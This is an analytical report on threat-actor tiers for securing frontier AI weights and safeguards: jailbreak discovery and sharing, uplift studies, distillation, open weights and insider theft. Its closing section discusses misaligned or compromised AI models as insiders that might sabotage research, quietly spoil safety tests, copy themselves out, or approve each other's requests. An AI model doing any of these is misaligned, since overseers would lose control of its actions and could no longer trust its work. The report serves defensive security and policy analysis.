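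AISI found that each tenfold increase in computing improved results by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off up to 100 million tokens. If that pattern continued, states and other rich attackers would keep their lead on difficult targets. But once a model can break into a network in 12 runs out of 12 for $168 each, having $10 million to spend gives an attacker no further advantage on that network. The difference between OC2 and OC4 largely disappears for such targets. The difference should last longer for targets that resemble Irregular's elite challenges, or that an attacker can reach only through a person or by entering a building.

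The order of the tiers will therefore probably stay the same, but that doesn't protect a developer whose defences date from 2024. Its weights are safe only if those defences can stop the attackers it faces, however those attackers rank against others. Defensive AI can help if the developer uses it and fixes the weaknesses it finds. Some older measures also remain useful, such as limiting how fast weights can leave a system. This slows copying however capable the thief's AI is, unless the thief can get around the limit.

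### How quickly do the definitions go out of date?

A common measure of AI progress is the length of the longest tasks that models complete reliably, based on how long each would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded the new trend. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend across roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks.

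METR measures a wider set of tasks, mostly in software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models completed tasks of up to 27 hours half the time.

At these rates, the length of tasks that models can handle grows in a year to about three times what it was on AISI's older estimate, six times on its newer one, and ten times on METR's. RAND's tier definitions are more than two years old. Task length isn't the same as danger to a well-guarded company, so the scores can't simply be scaled up by the same factor. But using the 2024 scores for hacking methods without rechecking them is hard to defend.

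The definitions also leave unclear how the tiers should account for improvements in AI tools. RAND measures OC3 operations against a team of ten experienced professionals. If those professionals have 2026's AI tools, OC3 has become more dangerous, and SL3 has to become stronger to keep its meaning. If OC3 means what such a team could do in 2024, SL3 can stay as it is, but many smaller groups now belong in OC3. Two developers could therefore both claim SL3 in good faith while preparing for quite different attackers.

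Re-scoring on a schedule would deal with the first interpretation. There is a strong case for reviewing hacking methods at least every six months, while methods involving bribery or physical access could probably wait a few years. But expert panels may struggle to keep up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their workshop in May 2025 and published in 2026, by which time models had improved considerably.

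Defining tiers by what an attacker can do would deal with the second problem. For hacking, a tier could mean the ability to break into a hardened network with no known way in and no inside help, whether the attacker is one person with an AI agent or a team of ten. Headcount and money would still be useful for describing bribery, surveillance and physical operations. But ability-based tiers need tests, and tests also become outdated. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to beat it did so the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

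A standard could combine the two by treating a closed model's success on such a test as a warning. Attackers would probably have an open-weight model of similar ability some months later. AISI's estimate of this lag starts at four months, so a developer might have only that long to re-score the affected methods and strengthen its defences. That is little time to rebuild a company's security, so developers would need to plan the stronger measures before any model passed the test.

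## Do the tiers fit people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface?

RAND's tiers fit misuse poorly, and developers mostly grade misusers on a different scale. Their policies refer to novices, people with a technical degree, experts and state programmes. These labels describe what somebody knows about biology, chemistry or hacking before using the model, and sometimes how much money they have, but not how good they are at getting past safeguards.

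### Novices, graduates, experts and states

James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood on April 21, 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These are seven of the developers' descriptions for CBRN weapons:

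| Developer | Least capable attacker named | Most capable attacker named |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | "A non-subject matter expert" | The same |
| **G42** | Someone with only introductory biology experience | "A determined actor" |
| **Google DeepMind** | Actors with low resources | Actors with medium resources |
| **OpenAI** | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "An expert" |
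| **Microsoft** | A medium-skilled actor, for example with a scientific or technical education | An expert with PhD-level education in a related field |
| **Anthropic** | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" |
| **Meta** | Low-skill actors, alone or in small cells | A group with extensive resources |

The same person can fall into different tiers on these scales. Someone with a bachelor's degree in biology is a novice under OpenAI's policy but medium-skilled under Microsoft's. A trial showing that a model greatly helped biology graduates would therefore be evidence about OpenAI's bottom tier but Microsoft's middle tier.

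The AI developer Magic gives one of the fullest descriptions of an attacker who would use a model for cyberattacks. This person has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, works for three months and spends $1 million on computing. On RAND's scale, the time and budget match OC3, but the number of people matches OC1. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker for either kind of harm.

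James Zhang objects that many policies never define "expert" or "well-resourced", or explain how medium skill differs from low skill. This affects how developers test their models. For example, whether a tester should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six separate attributes.

The criticism doesn't apply equally to every developer. Microsoft ties "expert" to a level of education, and Anthropic's current policy gives an example of "well-resourced", a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates. But even a PhD is a rough guide to expertise, since a biologist who works entirely on a computer may never have grown a virus.

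### How misuse differs from theft

A misuser's label describes the person before the model helps them. If the uplift is large enough, a novice can do some of the work of a graduate or an expert. Thieves can also use AI, but only models they already have access to, whereas a misuser gets help from the same model that the safeguards are supposed to protect. A developer therefore has to reassess its weakest attackers with each new model, even if the people haven't changed.

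Getting past safeguards also takes different skills from building a weapon. A virologist may not know how to jailbreak a model, and a hobbyist who jailbreaks models may have no laboratory experience. RAND assumes that attackers in each tier can do everything those in lower tiers can, but neither of these two people can do everything the other can.

A novice can use a specialist's jailbreak without ever meeting the specialist, because people can share jailbreaks. Suppose 1,000 novices want to misuse a model, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a jailbreak alone. The chance that any of them succeeds is about 10 percent. If one specialist has a 50 percent chance of finding a jailbreak and will post it online, the chance that all 1,000 novices have one rises to at least 50 percent. A developer that tested its safeguards only on novices would probably have seen them hold, but the safeguards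 could still fail once novices had the specialist's jailbreak.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections with this in mind. It found in testing that experts need significant effort to find a universal jailbreak, so it concentrates on keeping the most effective ones from becoming widely available. It pays rewards for jailbreaks that their finders might otherwise sell or share, and it works with outside firms that watch public forums and black markets. Some jailbreaks matter less because they make the model's answers much worse, so a novice who uses one may gain little.

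A developer cannot take back stolen weights, but it can strengthen its filters after someone discovers a jailbreak. Anthropic aims to do so within days to weeks. It expects most of the CBRN risk to come from long projects in which people need the model's help repeatedly, so a jailbreak that works for three days would be of limited use to them.

The same repair time could be much too long for cyberattacks. In AISI's tests on a simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off typically broke in within about 15 hours. A hacker whose jailbreak worked as well as turning the safeguards off could finish the attack before the developer noticed the jailbreak.

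### Anthropic's upper biological threshold

The top of the misuse scale is especially hard to define, and Anthropic has changed its definition more than once. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the CBRN weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". Testers applying it needed some idea of what such a programme could already do, which governments tend to keep secret.

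According to James Zhang, by February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help such programmes, even after extensive tests. The company warned that a clear answer "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". It had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research, and said that concluding that a model was below the threshold took more subjective judgement than it would like.

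The April 2026 version of the policy gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the attackers, and such teams need not belong to a state. On May 26, Anthropic revised the threshold again to "better track the threat model of concern". The July update kept that wording.

Anthropic now asks whether a model can replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons with consequences as severe as those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to take such a weapon from design to release without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic suggests there are perhaps hundreds. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

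The new wording is better because it specifies what the attacker lacks instead of the kind of attacker, so a state, a company and a terrorist group with the same money and staff would all count. The fixed date also helps, because if testers compared each model with the other tools available at the time, the baseline would rise with every release and a dangerous model could seem to add little.

It doesn't make the threshold much easier to rule out. To test it directly, a developer would have to hire a team of recent PhD graduates, give them millions of dollars and plenty of time, and ask them to create a weapon, which nobody should do. Developers have to rely on smaller tasks and specialists' opinions instead. If a team fails at those tasks, a more skilled team might still succeed, or the same team might do better with different prompts. James Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine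 learning, who made a similar point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, saying that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### How much do models help novices?

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from problems that people solve on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Of the 57 participants, 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, and ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest.

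Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, nearly three and a half times as high. The study, revised in March 2026, describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

Experts without AI had tried four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat them on three. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 28 percent and the experts 22 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

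These results concern people at the bottom of the misuse scale. They support the worry that a novice who has a model may no longer perform like a novice, at least when answering questions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the participants were solving test problems, many of which a developer might let its model answer. Also, only 11 percent of them used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections.

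The gains were much smaller in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models with their safety filters off.

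Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced participants' chances of success or more than doubled them. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

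*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on the reading that novices in this trial mainly lacked practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. It uses the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to examine a cloning task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. According to the original analysis, 56 of the participants with models requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which would be a 21 percent success rate for the hands-on work.

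The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 participants had both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice about a choice that required no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models would therefore probably show more uplift.

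The laboratory trial comes close to testing the people covered by Anthropic's lower biological threshold, although most participants hadn't finished a degree. It doesn't test the small teams the threshold also covers, because all the participants worked alone.

### Hackers, and people who already know a lot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) compared people at different skill levels. In this RAND trial for AISI, run from September 2025 to January 2026, 157 participants attempted three simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Half of them had AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

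AI helped novices most with the first steps. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models gave people some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. This help is hard to block because a novice attacker's first questions about networks look much like a student's.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of that half needed at least three follow-ups. So about a fifth of all participants with AI met substantial resistance, although persistence might have been enough to overcome it.

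The trial's results apply to attackers below expert level, roughly OC1 and the lower part of OC2. They are already dated, because novices with 2026's AI agents can solve hacking exercises that people using 2025's chatbots could not solve.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial, from November 2026, that made a narrower comparison. Novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam, a new AI model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Those with Beam scored lower, but the trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

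Comparing a new model with an existing one shows whether releasing the new one would add to the danger, but not how much AI helps novices overall. If ten releases in a row each increased novices' abilities by 10 percent, no single release would look alarming, but together they would multiply those abilities by about 2.6.

There is much less evidence about experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that experts may use AI to cross into neighbouring fields. A chemist who already knows how to run a laboratory, for example, might need help only with the biology. There seem to be no published laboratory trials that measure this. James Zhang reports that Anthropic's tests with experts suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was a "force multiplier" for research but could not produce truly new insights. That finding is relevant to the upper biological threshold,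 but it is a judgement about a model from February 2026.

Researchers have mostly tested novices, who are easier to recruit than experts and much more numerous, but are also the furthest from being able to build a weapon. An expert needs much less help to become dangerous, so a model could provide that help while novices in a trial were still failing.

### Measuring safeguards by effort

An uplift trial measures what somebody gains from a model's help, but developers also need to know how hard that help is to get. AISI's specialists attack developers' safeguards, and AISI considers how much effort the specialists need to find a jailbreak. Effort can include hours of skilled work, money, and the number of accounts or requests.

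This measure can be compared with RAND's tiers, which are also based on people, time and money. If specialists need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, an OC2 attacker with the same skills and four weeks to work has more than enough time, at 160 hours. If the jailbreak takes 2,000 hours, the OC2 attacker will probably fail, but an OC3 team of ten could find it in about five weeks.

The comparison applies only to the person who finds the jailbreak. Once that person shares it, another user may need only a few minutes. A developer would therefore also want to estimate how long a jailbreak circulates before the developer blocks it, how much it degrades the model's answers, and how many accounts an attacker would lose while using it. The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak may also fall as attackers use AI to search.

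Anthropic partly accounts for this by aiming to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established reward programmes combined. A group is a better benchmark than a single tester because real attackers can also pool their discoveries. But the participants are people willing to report what they find, so they may not include anyone as capable as a state's specialists.

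### Grading legitimate users

Safeguards against misuse also hinder people with good reasons to ask dangerous questions, such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic lets organisations apply for exemptions from some of its filters. To qualify, an organisation must prove that it is legitimate and have an established relationship with the company, basic security measures and a record of following the rules. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the filters back on. Its October 2024 plans also included judging whether the intended use was beneficial.

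Under trusted access, the developer grades people by how much it trusts them, which can reverse their order on an attacker scale. A virology laboratory would rank near the top of that scale for ability but would also be among the first to qualify for an exemption from the filters, while an anonymous novice ranks at the bottom and gets the strictest filters. This is sensible if the vetting works, since the laboratory could do much of the work without AI.

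A vetted account is also worth stealing. The Lapsus$ hackers bought working passwords on criminal markets, and a misuser could try to buy an exempt laboratory's passwords the same way. If the laboratory has only SL1 security, an OC2 attacker might break in and get help that the developer's public safeguards would have blocked. Anthropic might catch the intruder through monitoring, but its safeguards against misuse depend partly on how well its customers resist ordinary hacking.

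A developer can also vet every user of a model. According to James Zhang, Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the public because of concerns about cyberattacks. Doing this excludes most customers, so it is likely to be practical only for the most dangerous models or for a limited time.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. A rival company could do this without permission by opening many ordinary accounts and asking ordinary questions. It might have the budget of an OC4 attacker and excellent AI engineers, but it wouldn't need to break into anything, jailbreak the model or know anything about weapons.

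Such a campaign could be hard to spot. Ten thousand accounts that each sent 100 requests a day would collect 30 million answers in 30 days, and no single account would look unusual for a business customer. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the computing would cost $150,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate. Even if the developer charged six times that, the campaign would fit within OC3's budget.

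Refusing dangerous requests doesn't stop this, because most of the requests aren't dangerous. The developer has to notice that thousands of accounts belong together, for example from their payment details or the pattern of their questions. It can also check customers' identities or limit how much they use the model.

The new model is a less complete copy than stolen weights would be, because it learns only from the answers it is trained on. If the filters hold, it won't learn directly from the answers they block. But it may still pick up general abilities in biology or hacking, and the original developer's filters and monitoring won't apply to it.

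In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less dangerous ASL-2 models against distillation. It explained that these models hadn't reached harmful capability thresholds, but that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. The later ASL-3 standard lists corporate espionage teams among the thieves that security measures must stop. It isn't obvious whether that includes a company that distills a model through paid accounts without accessing the weights.

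### Open weights admit every tier

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone from OC1 to OC5 can get them immediately. As with stolen weights, the developer can't monitor the model's use, recall it or stop people from training away its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person can also pass an altered copy to many others. Sharing an altered copy is like sharing a jailbreak, except that the developer can never fix it.

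The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't rely on keeping any particular attacker out, so it matters who would gain from the model, how much, and how many such people there are. Tse and colleagues, who work for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, conclude that developers should set lower capability thresholds for taking action on open-weight models than on closed ones. They also stress the benefits of openness, including for defenders, who can inspect an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

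Attackers won't all benefit equally at first, because the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from these models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But only one of those attackers has to retrain the model. If somebody then offers the altered version online, novices can use it without owning any special hardware. AISI's estimate of $46 for a long GLM-5.2 run suggests that running an open-weight model can also be cheap.

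OpenAI considered these risks before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. James Zhang reports that on a test of practical biology knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The top models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but other open-weight models already performed about as well. Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so a series of small increases can add up.

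Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had said little publicly about which attackers concern them. These developers have the most reason to discuss this, since they can't correct a mistake after release.

Open-weight models also limit what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. Once an open-weight model gives the same dangerous help, a novice has no need to jailbreak the closed one. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking range from four to seven months. A developer that makes its closed model very hard to jailbreak may therefore delay misuse by only months, unless open-weight developers also withhold the dangerous abilities.

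## Where do insiders belong?

An insider may have no money, no team and little hacking skill, yet already have access that an outside attacker would spend months trying to get. RAND's tiers rise with an attacker's resources, so they are a poor fit for such a person.

Suppose stealing a model's weights takes four steps: getting into the company's network, taking over a useful account, reaching the systems that hold the weights, and copying the files out. A criminal group with a 60 percent chance at each step succeeds about 13 percent of the time. An engineer who already works on those systems only has to copy the files out. Even if the engineer is half as likely as the group to succeed at that step, the engineer's chance of getting the weights is 30 percent. Network defences that halved the group's chance at the first step would cut its overall chance to about 6.5 percent, but the engineer's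 would stay at 30 percent.

### Why insiders share a tier with crime syndicates

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations and industrial spies. It acknowledges that this tier is more varied than the others, but includes insiders because robust protection against them takes about as much investment as robust protection against syndicates. The measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes every measure that either kind of attacker makes necessary.

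Some of the most important measures work against both insiders and outside hackers. RAND recommends letting fewer people access the weights, requiring those people to use software that hinders copying, and having two independent layers of security. These measures also hinder a hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop, because the hacker faces the same restrictions as the employee. Other measures help mainly against one group. For example, fast software updates do little to stop an engineer with a grudge.

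Taking the union is a sensible way to write a checklist, since a developer gets both kinds of protection without having to decide whether a syndicate is more dangerous than an engineer. But the tier number then reflects the attacker's resources for outsiders and the defender's costs for insiders. The cost argument seems reasonable for the disgruntled employees RAND gives as an example, but less so for a chief executive who can overrule the people running the defences.

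This grouping leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, one level down, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Some SL2 measures still hinder insiders, such as logging sensitive interactions and keeping the weights on servers instead of laptops. But a developer worried only about attackers with modest means might choose SL2, even though resentful employees fit that description and SL2's threat model excludes them.

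RAND's follow-up on research know-how has the same gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce insider-threat programmes at their third level, even though their experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every tier.

### Resources against access

The table below separates two things that a single tier number combines. The rows show whose resources back the attacker, and the columns show what access the attacker starts with. Each cell gives the tier that best fits RAND's definitions.

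| Resources | No access | Ordinary work access | Can work with the weights | Can overrule the defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The attacker's own** | Lone hacker: OC1 or OC2 | Unhappy office employee: OC3 | **Disgruntled engineer:** OC3 | **Chief executive:** OC3 |
| **A criminal group's** | Crime syndicate: OC3 | **Bribed contractor:** OC3 | Bribed engineer: OC3 | Blackmailed chief executive: OC3 |
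| **A state's** | Intelligence service: OC4 or OC5 | Spy in a junior job: OC4 or OC5 | **Senior researcher recruited by a state:** OC4 or OC5 | Chief executive working for a state: OC4 or OC5 |

The chief executive is in the top row because no outside organisation is involved, though they may be far richer than a lone hacker.

Attackers become more dangerous down each column and from left to right along each row. The scale captures most of the increase down the columns but little of it along the rows. Seven of the twelve cells are rated OC3, ranging from a syndicate with no access to a blackmailed chief executive.

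The simplest example of the problem is the syndicate and the bribed contractor, which may be the same group before and after a successful bribe. The bribe clearly brings the group closer to the weights but doesn't change its tier.

The bribed contractor and the disgruntled engineer also share a tier, but it isn't obvious which is more dangerous. The contractor has a criminal group's money and skills behind them, while the engineer has much more direct access to the weights. A company that separates its internal networks well might stop the contractor and still lose the weights to the engineer. A company with weak internal networks but strict controls on copying might have the opposite problem.

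The scale wrongly ranks the chief executive below an intelligence service. A defence that holds against OC4 should also hold against everyone in OC3, but a chief executive might order the security team to make a copy or switch off a control. A system that could hold off an intelligence service for a year might therefore fail against a chief executive in an afternoon. The disgruntled engineer is a less extreme case, since SL4's hardware limits on how fast data can leave would apply to the engineer too.

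The scale better fits the senior researcher recruited by a state, who has both strong backing and valuable access. OC5 allows for access prepared long in advance. OC4 doesn't specify any such access, so a developer planning for it would have to decide whether to assume that one of its researchers already works for the attacker.

### What real insiders had

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that he was still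 uploading files to his personal cloud account in spring 2023.

Ding seems to have had few resources. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In closing arguments, Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). On money and skill alone he would be in OC1 or OC2, but his job gave him access to material that a well-funded outsider would have struggled to reach.

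In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stand, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

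The case is better evidence about stealing know-how than about stealing weights. Even if the stolen pages filled a gigabyte, a transfer limit of one megabyte per second would have delayed Ding by only about 17 minutes, while copying a terabyte of weights at that speed would take more than a week.

Disputes between AI companies can be even harder to classify, because employees who change jobs take knowledge with them without necessarily stealing anything. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit on June 15, 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of those employees, the engineer Xuechen Li, to take xAI's secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that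 xAI may not amend its complaint.

The engineers had legitimate access while they worked at xAI. If a rival had been directing them, its resources could have matched OC4's budget, but xAI didn't make a plausible case that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used its secrets. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't show that no engineer took anything.

A state can also recruit someone who already works at a company. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships at Twitter, a job that requires no hacking skill. A jury convicted him in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. In December 2024, an appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) reports.

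North Korea gets its IT workers hired for remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, and most of their pay goes to the government. The workers often depend on helpers abroad. In July 2025, a US judge sentenced one such helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept company laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme involved more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million.

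These workers start with the access any new remote employee gets, which is probably far from a frontier model's weights. A state backs them, but each placement is cheap and soon earns money. The scheme suggests that getting a spy hired may be easier than RAND's scores imply, at least for ordinary remote jobs. Getting a recruit onto the small team that handles the weights would be much harder. A profitable operation is also hard to place on a scale based partly on how much attackers can spend.

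### Should a standard leave some insiders out?

Anthropic's May 2025 revision excluded two groups from its ASL-3 security standard: insiders who can get access to systems that process weights, and state-compromised insiders. The first exclusion removes the two right-hand columns of the table, and the second removes the insiders in the bottom row.

The second exclusion is defensible. ASL-3 didn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, so it would have been odd to cover the people those states recruit. Companies may also be unable to identify these recruits. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting as the strongest feasible private substitute for government security clearances, but they don't know whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. If no company could meet a standard that covered these recruits, companies would have a reason to exaggerate their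 security.

A company often can't tell who is behind an insider. After an 11-day trial, the judge in Ding's case found too little evidence of a link to the Chinese government. A security team that catches somebody copying files will usually know much less than a court does, so it has to build the same defence against both kinds of insider, at least until it knows more.

Leaving out insiders with access to the weights is harder to justify. Strict controls on these people, such as having a colleague check every command or keeping machines off the internet, do slow research. Anthropic's argument that these employees are too few to matter depends on how many there are and how likely each is to attempt a theft. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of trying in a given year, the argument could be sound for a company with 20 such employees, where the chance of at least one attempt is about 2 percent,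 but weak for one with 200, where it is about 18 percent.

Anthropic's phrase "systems that process model weights" is also open to interpretation, and a broader reading weakens the standard's commitment. The phrase might cover a few engineers who can copy the files, or it might include most of the technical staff and perhaps technicians at an outside data centre.

This exclusion also weakens protection against criminals, whom ASL-3 was supposed to stop. A criminal group that takes over an engineer's account gains the engineer's access, as the Binance hackers did when they logged on to a wallet engineer's computer. If the company's defences weren't designed to stop that engineer, they may struggle to stop the group. The company can still look for signs of a hijacked account, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, but those signs may be missing if the hackers work from the engineer's own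 computer.

Employees are useful judges of security because they can ask themselves how they would steal the weights. If they could do it easily but the standard doesn't cover employees, the company hasn't broken a commitment that they could report.

Leaving out insiders recruited by a state is defensible for a model that a state would gain little from stealing, but leaving out everyone with access to the weights is a much larger concession. A developer could instead require that nobody be able to copy the full weights alone. That rule would apply whatever a person's motives or backers, and testers could check it by letting a trusted employee try.

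### Up to the chief executive

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends nearly the opposite for AI that can automate the work of large research teams. It says developers should show that the AI would not significantly help anyone cause catastrophic harm, even malicious insiders with maximum access. Developers would probably need an internal usage policy that neither the chief executive nor the most privileged technical staff could get around.

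The change makes sense because the danger is different. Anthropic's 2025 argument was mainly about novices and jailbreaks. At the automated-research threshold, one person with unrestricted use of the model might have the equivalent of a large team of top researchers without stealing anything. Anthropic therefore wants the controls to cover internal tools and unauthorised changes to a model as well as theft.

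At the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic doesn't mention employees as a separate group, although its call for protection against unauthorised access and modification at the higher one could cover them. At the automated-research threshold, the controls apply to everyone. The recommendations contain little between these two positions. A developer that waited until the automated-research threshold to introduce the controls would have to impose them on people used to working without them, including the executives who approve the security budget.

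Money alone won't restrain a chief executive, so there have to be some controls that no one person can remove, for instance because they need approval from people the chief executive can't dismiss. Anthropic's governance shows how difficult this is. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (the person in charge of carrying out the policy) make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must then share the assessment with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If an employee reports misconduct by the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

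Anthropic's plan relies more on monitoring insiders than on restricting them. Monitoring may deter an employee who expects to be caught and dismissed, but it is weaker against a chief executive unless someone with the power to intervene sees the results.

### AI models as insiders

Anthropic's plan treats AI systems as insiders alongside employees. The SL5 task force takes a similar view. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as "a distinct form of insider threat". A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, while a compromised one serves an outsider who has manipulated it.

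A compromised model resembles the bribed contractor because it combines an outsider's resources with inside access, much as the internal AI tool did in the Binance theft. An attacker could also hide instructions or misleading examples in data a developer collects from outside. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate such data until software and people have checked it, but they consider the best available checks insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

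A misaligned model would be closer to the disgruntled engineer, but RAND's definitions fit it even less well. It might have no money, yet a developer may run thousands of copies of it, which would exceed OC4's headcount of 100. Each copy could have expert hacking skills, and some could have access to research code.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, the defences against AI insiders overlap substantially with those against states. The overlap is clearest for theft. Cutting a network off from the internet, limiting how fast data can leave, and allowing only approved code to run near the weights would hinder both a spy and a model copying itself. But vetting interviews and confidentiality agreements have no obvious use against a model.

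Sabotage is harder to stop by these means, because a model that quietly spoils a safety test doesn't need to move any data out of the building. The first revision of the SL5 standard contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though the task force expects later revisions to address the threat more directly.

Such measures might include those Anthropic recommends for AI systems that have extensive access and might be able to carry out serious sabotage: reviewing their code, restricting and monitoring what they do, and testing whether they could cause irreversible damage unnoticed. Anthropic also wants evidence that these systems aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage their users. These precautions apply before a model can automate research, so Anthropic would constrain AI insiders before it constrains the most privileged human insiders.

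Some measures that work well against human insiders would need changes for AI models. Suppose two employees must approve any copying of the weights, and each has a 1 percent chance of being willing to help a thief. If they are independent, the chance that both would help is one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model probably share the same flaws, so if one copy approves the other's request, the risk might stay close to 1 percent. A person or a quite different model would be a better second approver.

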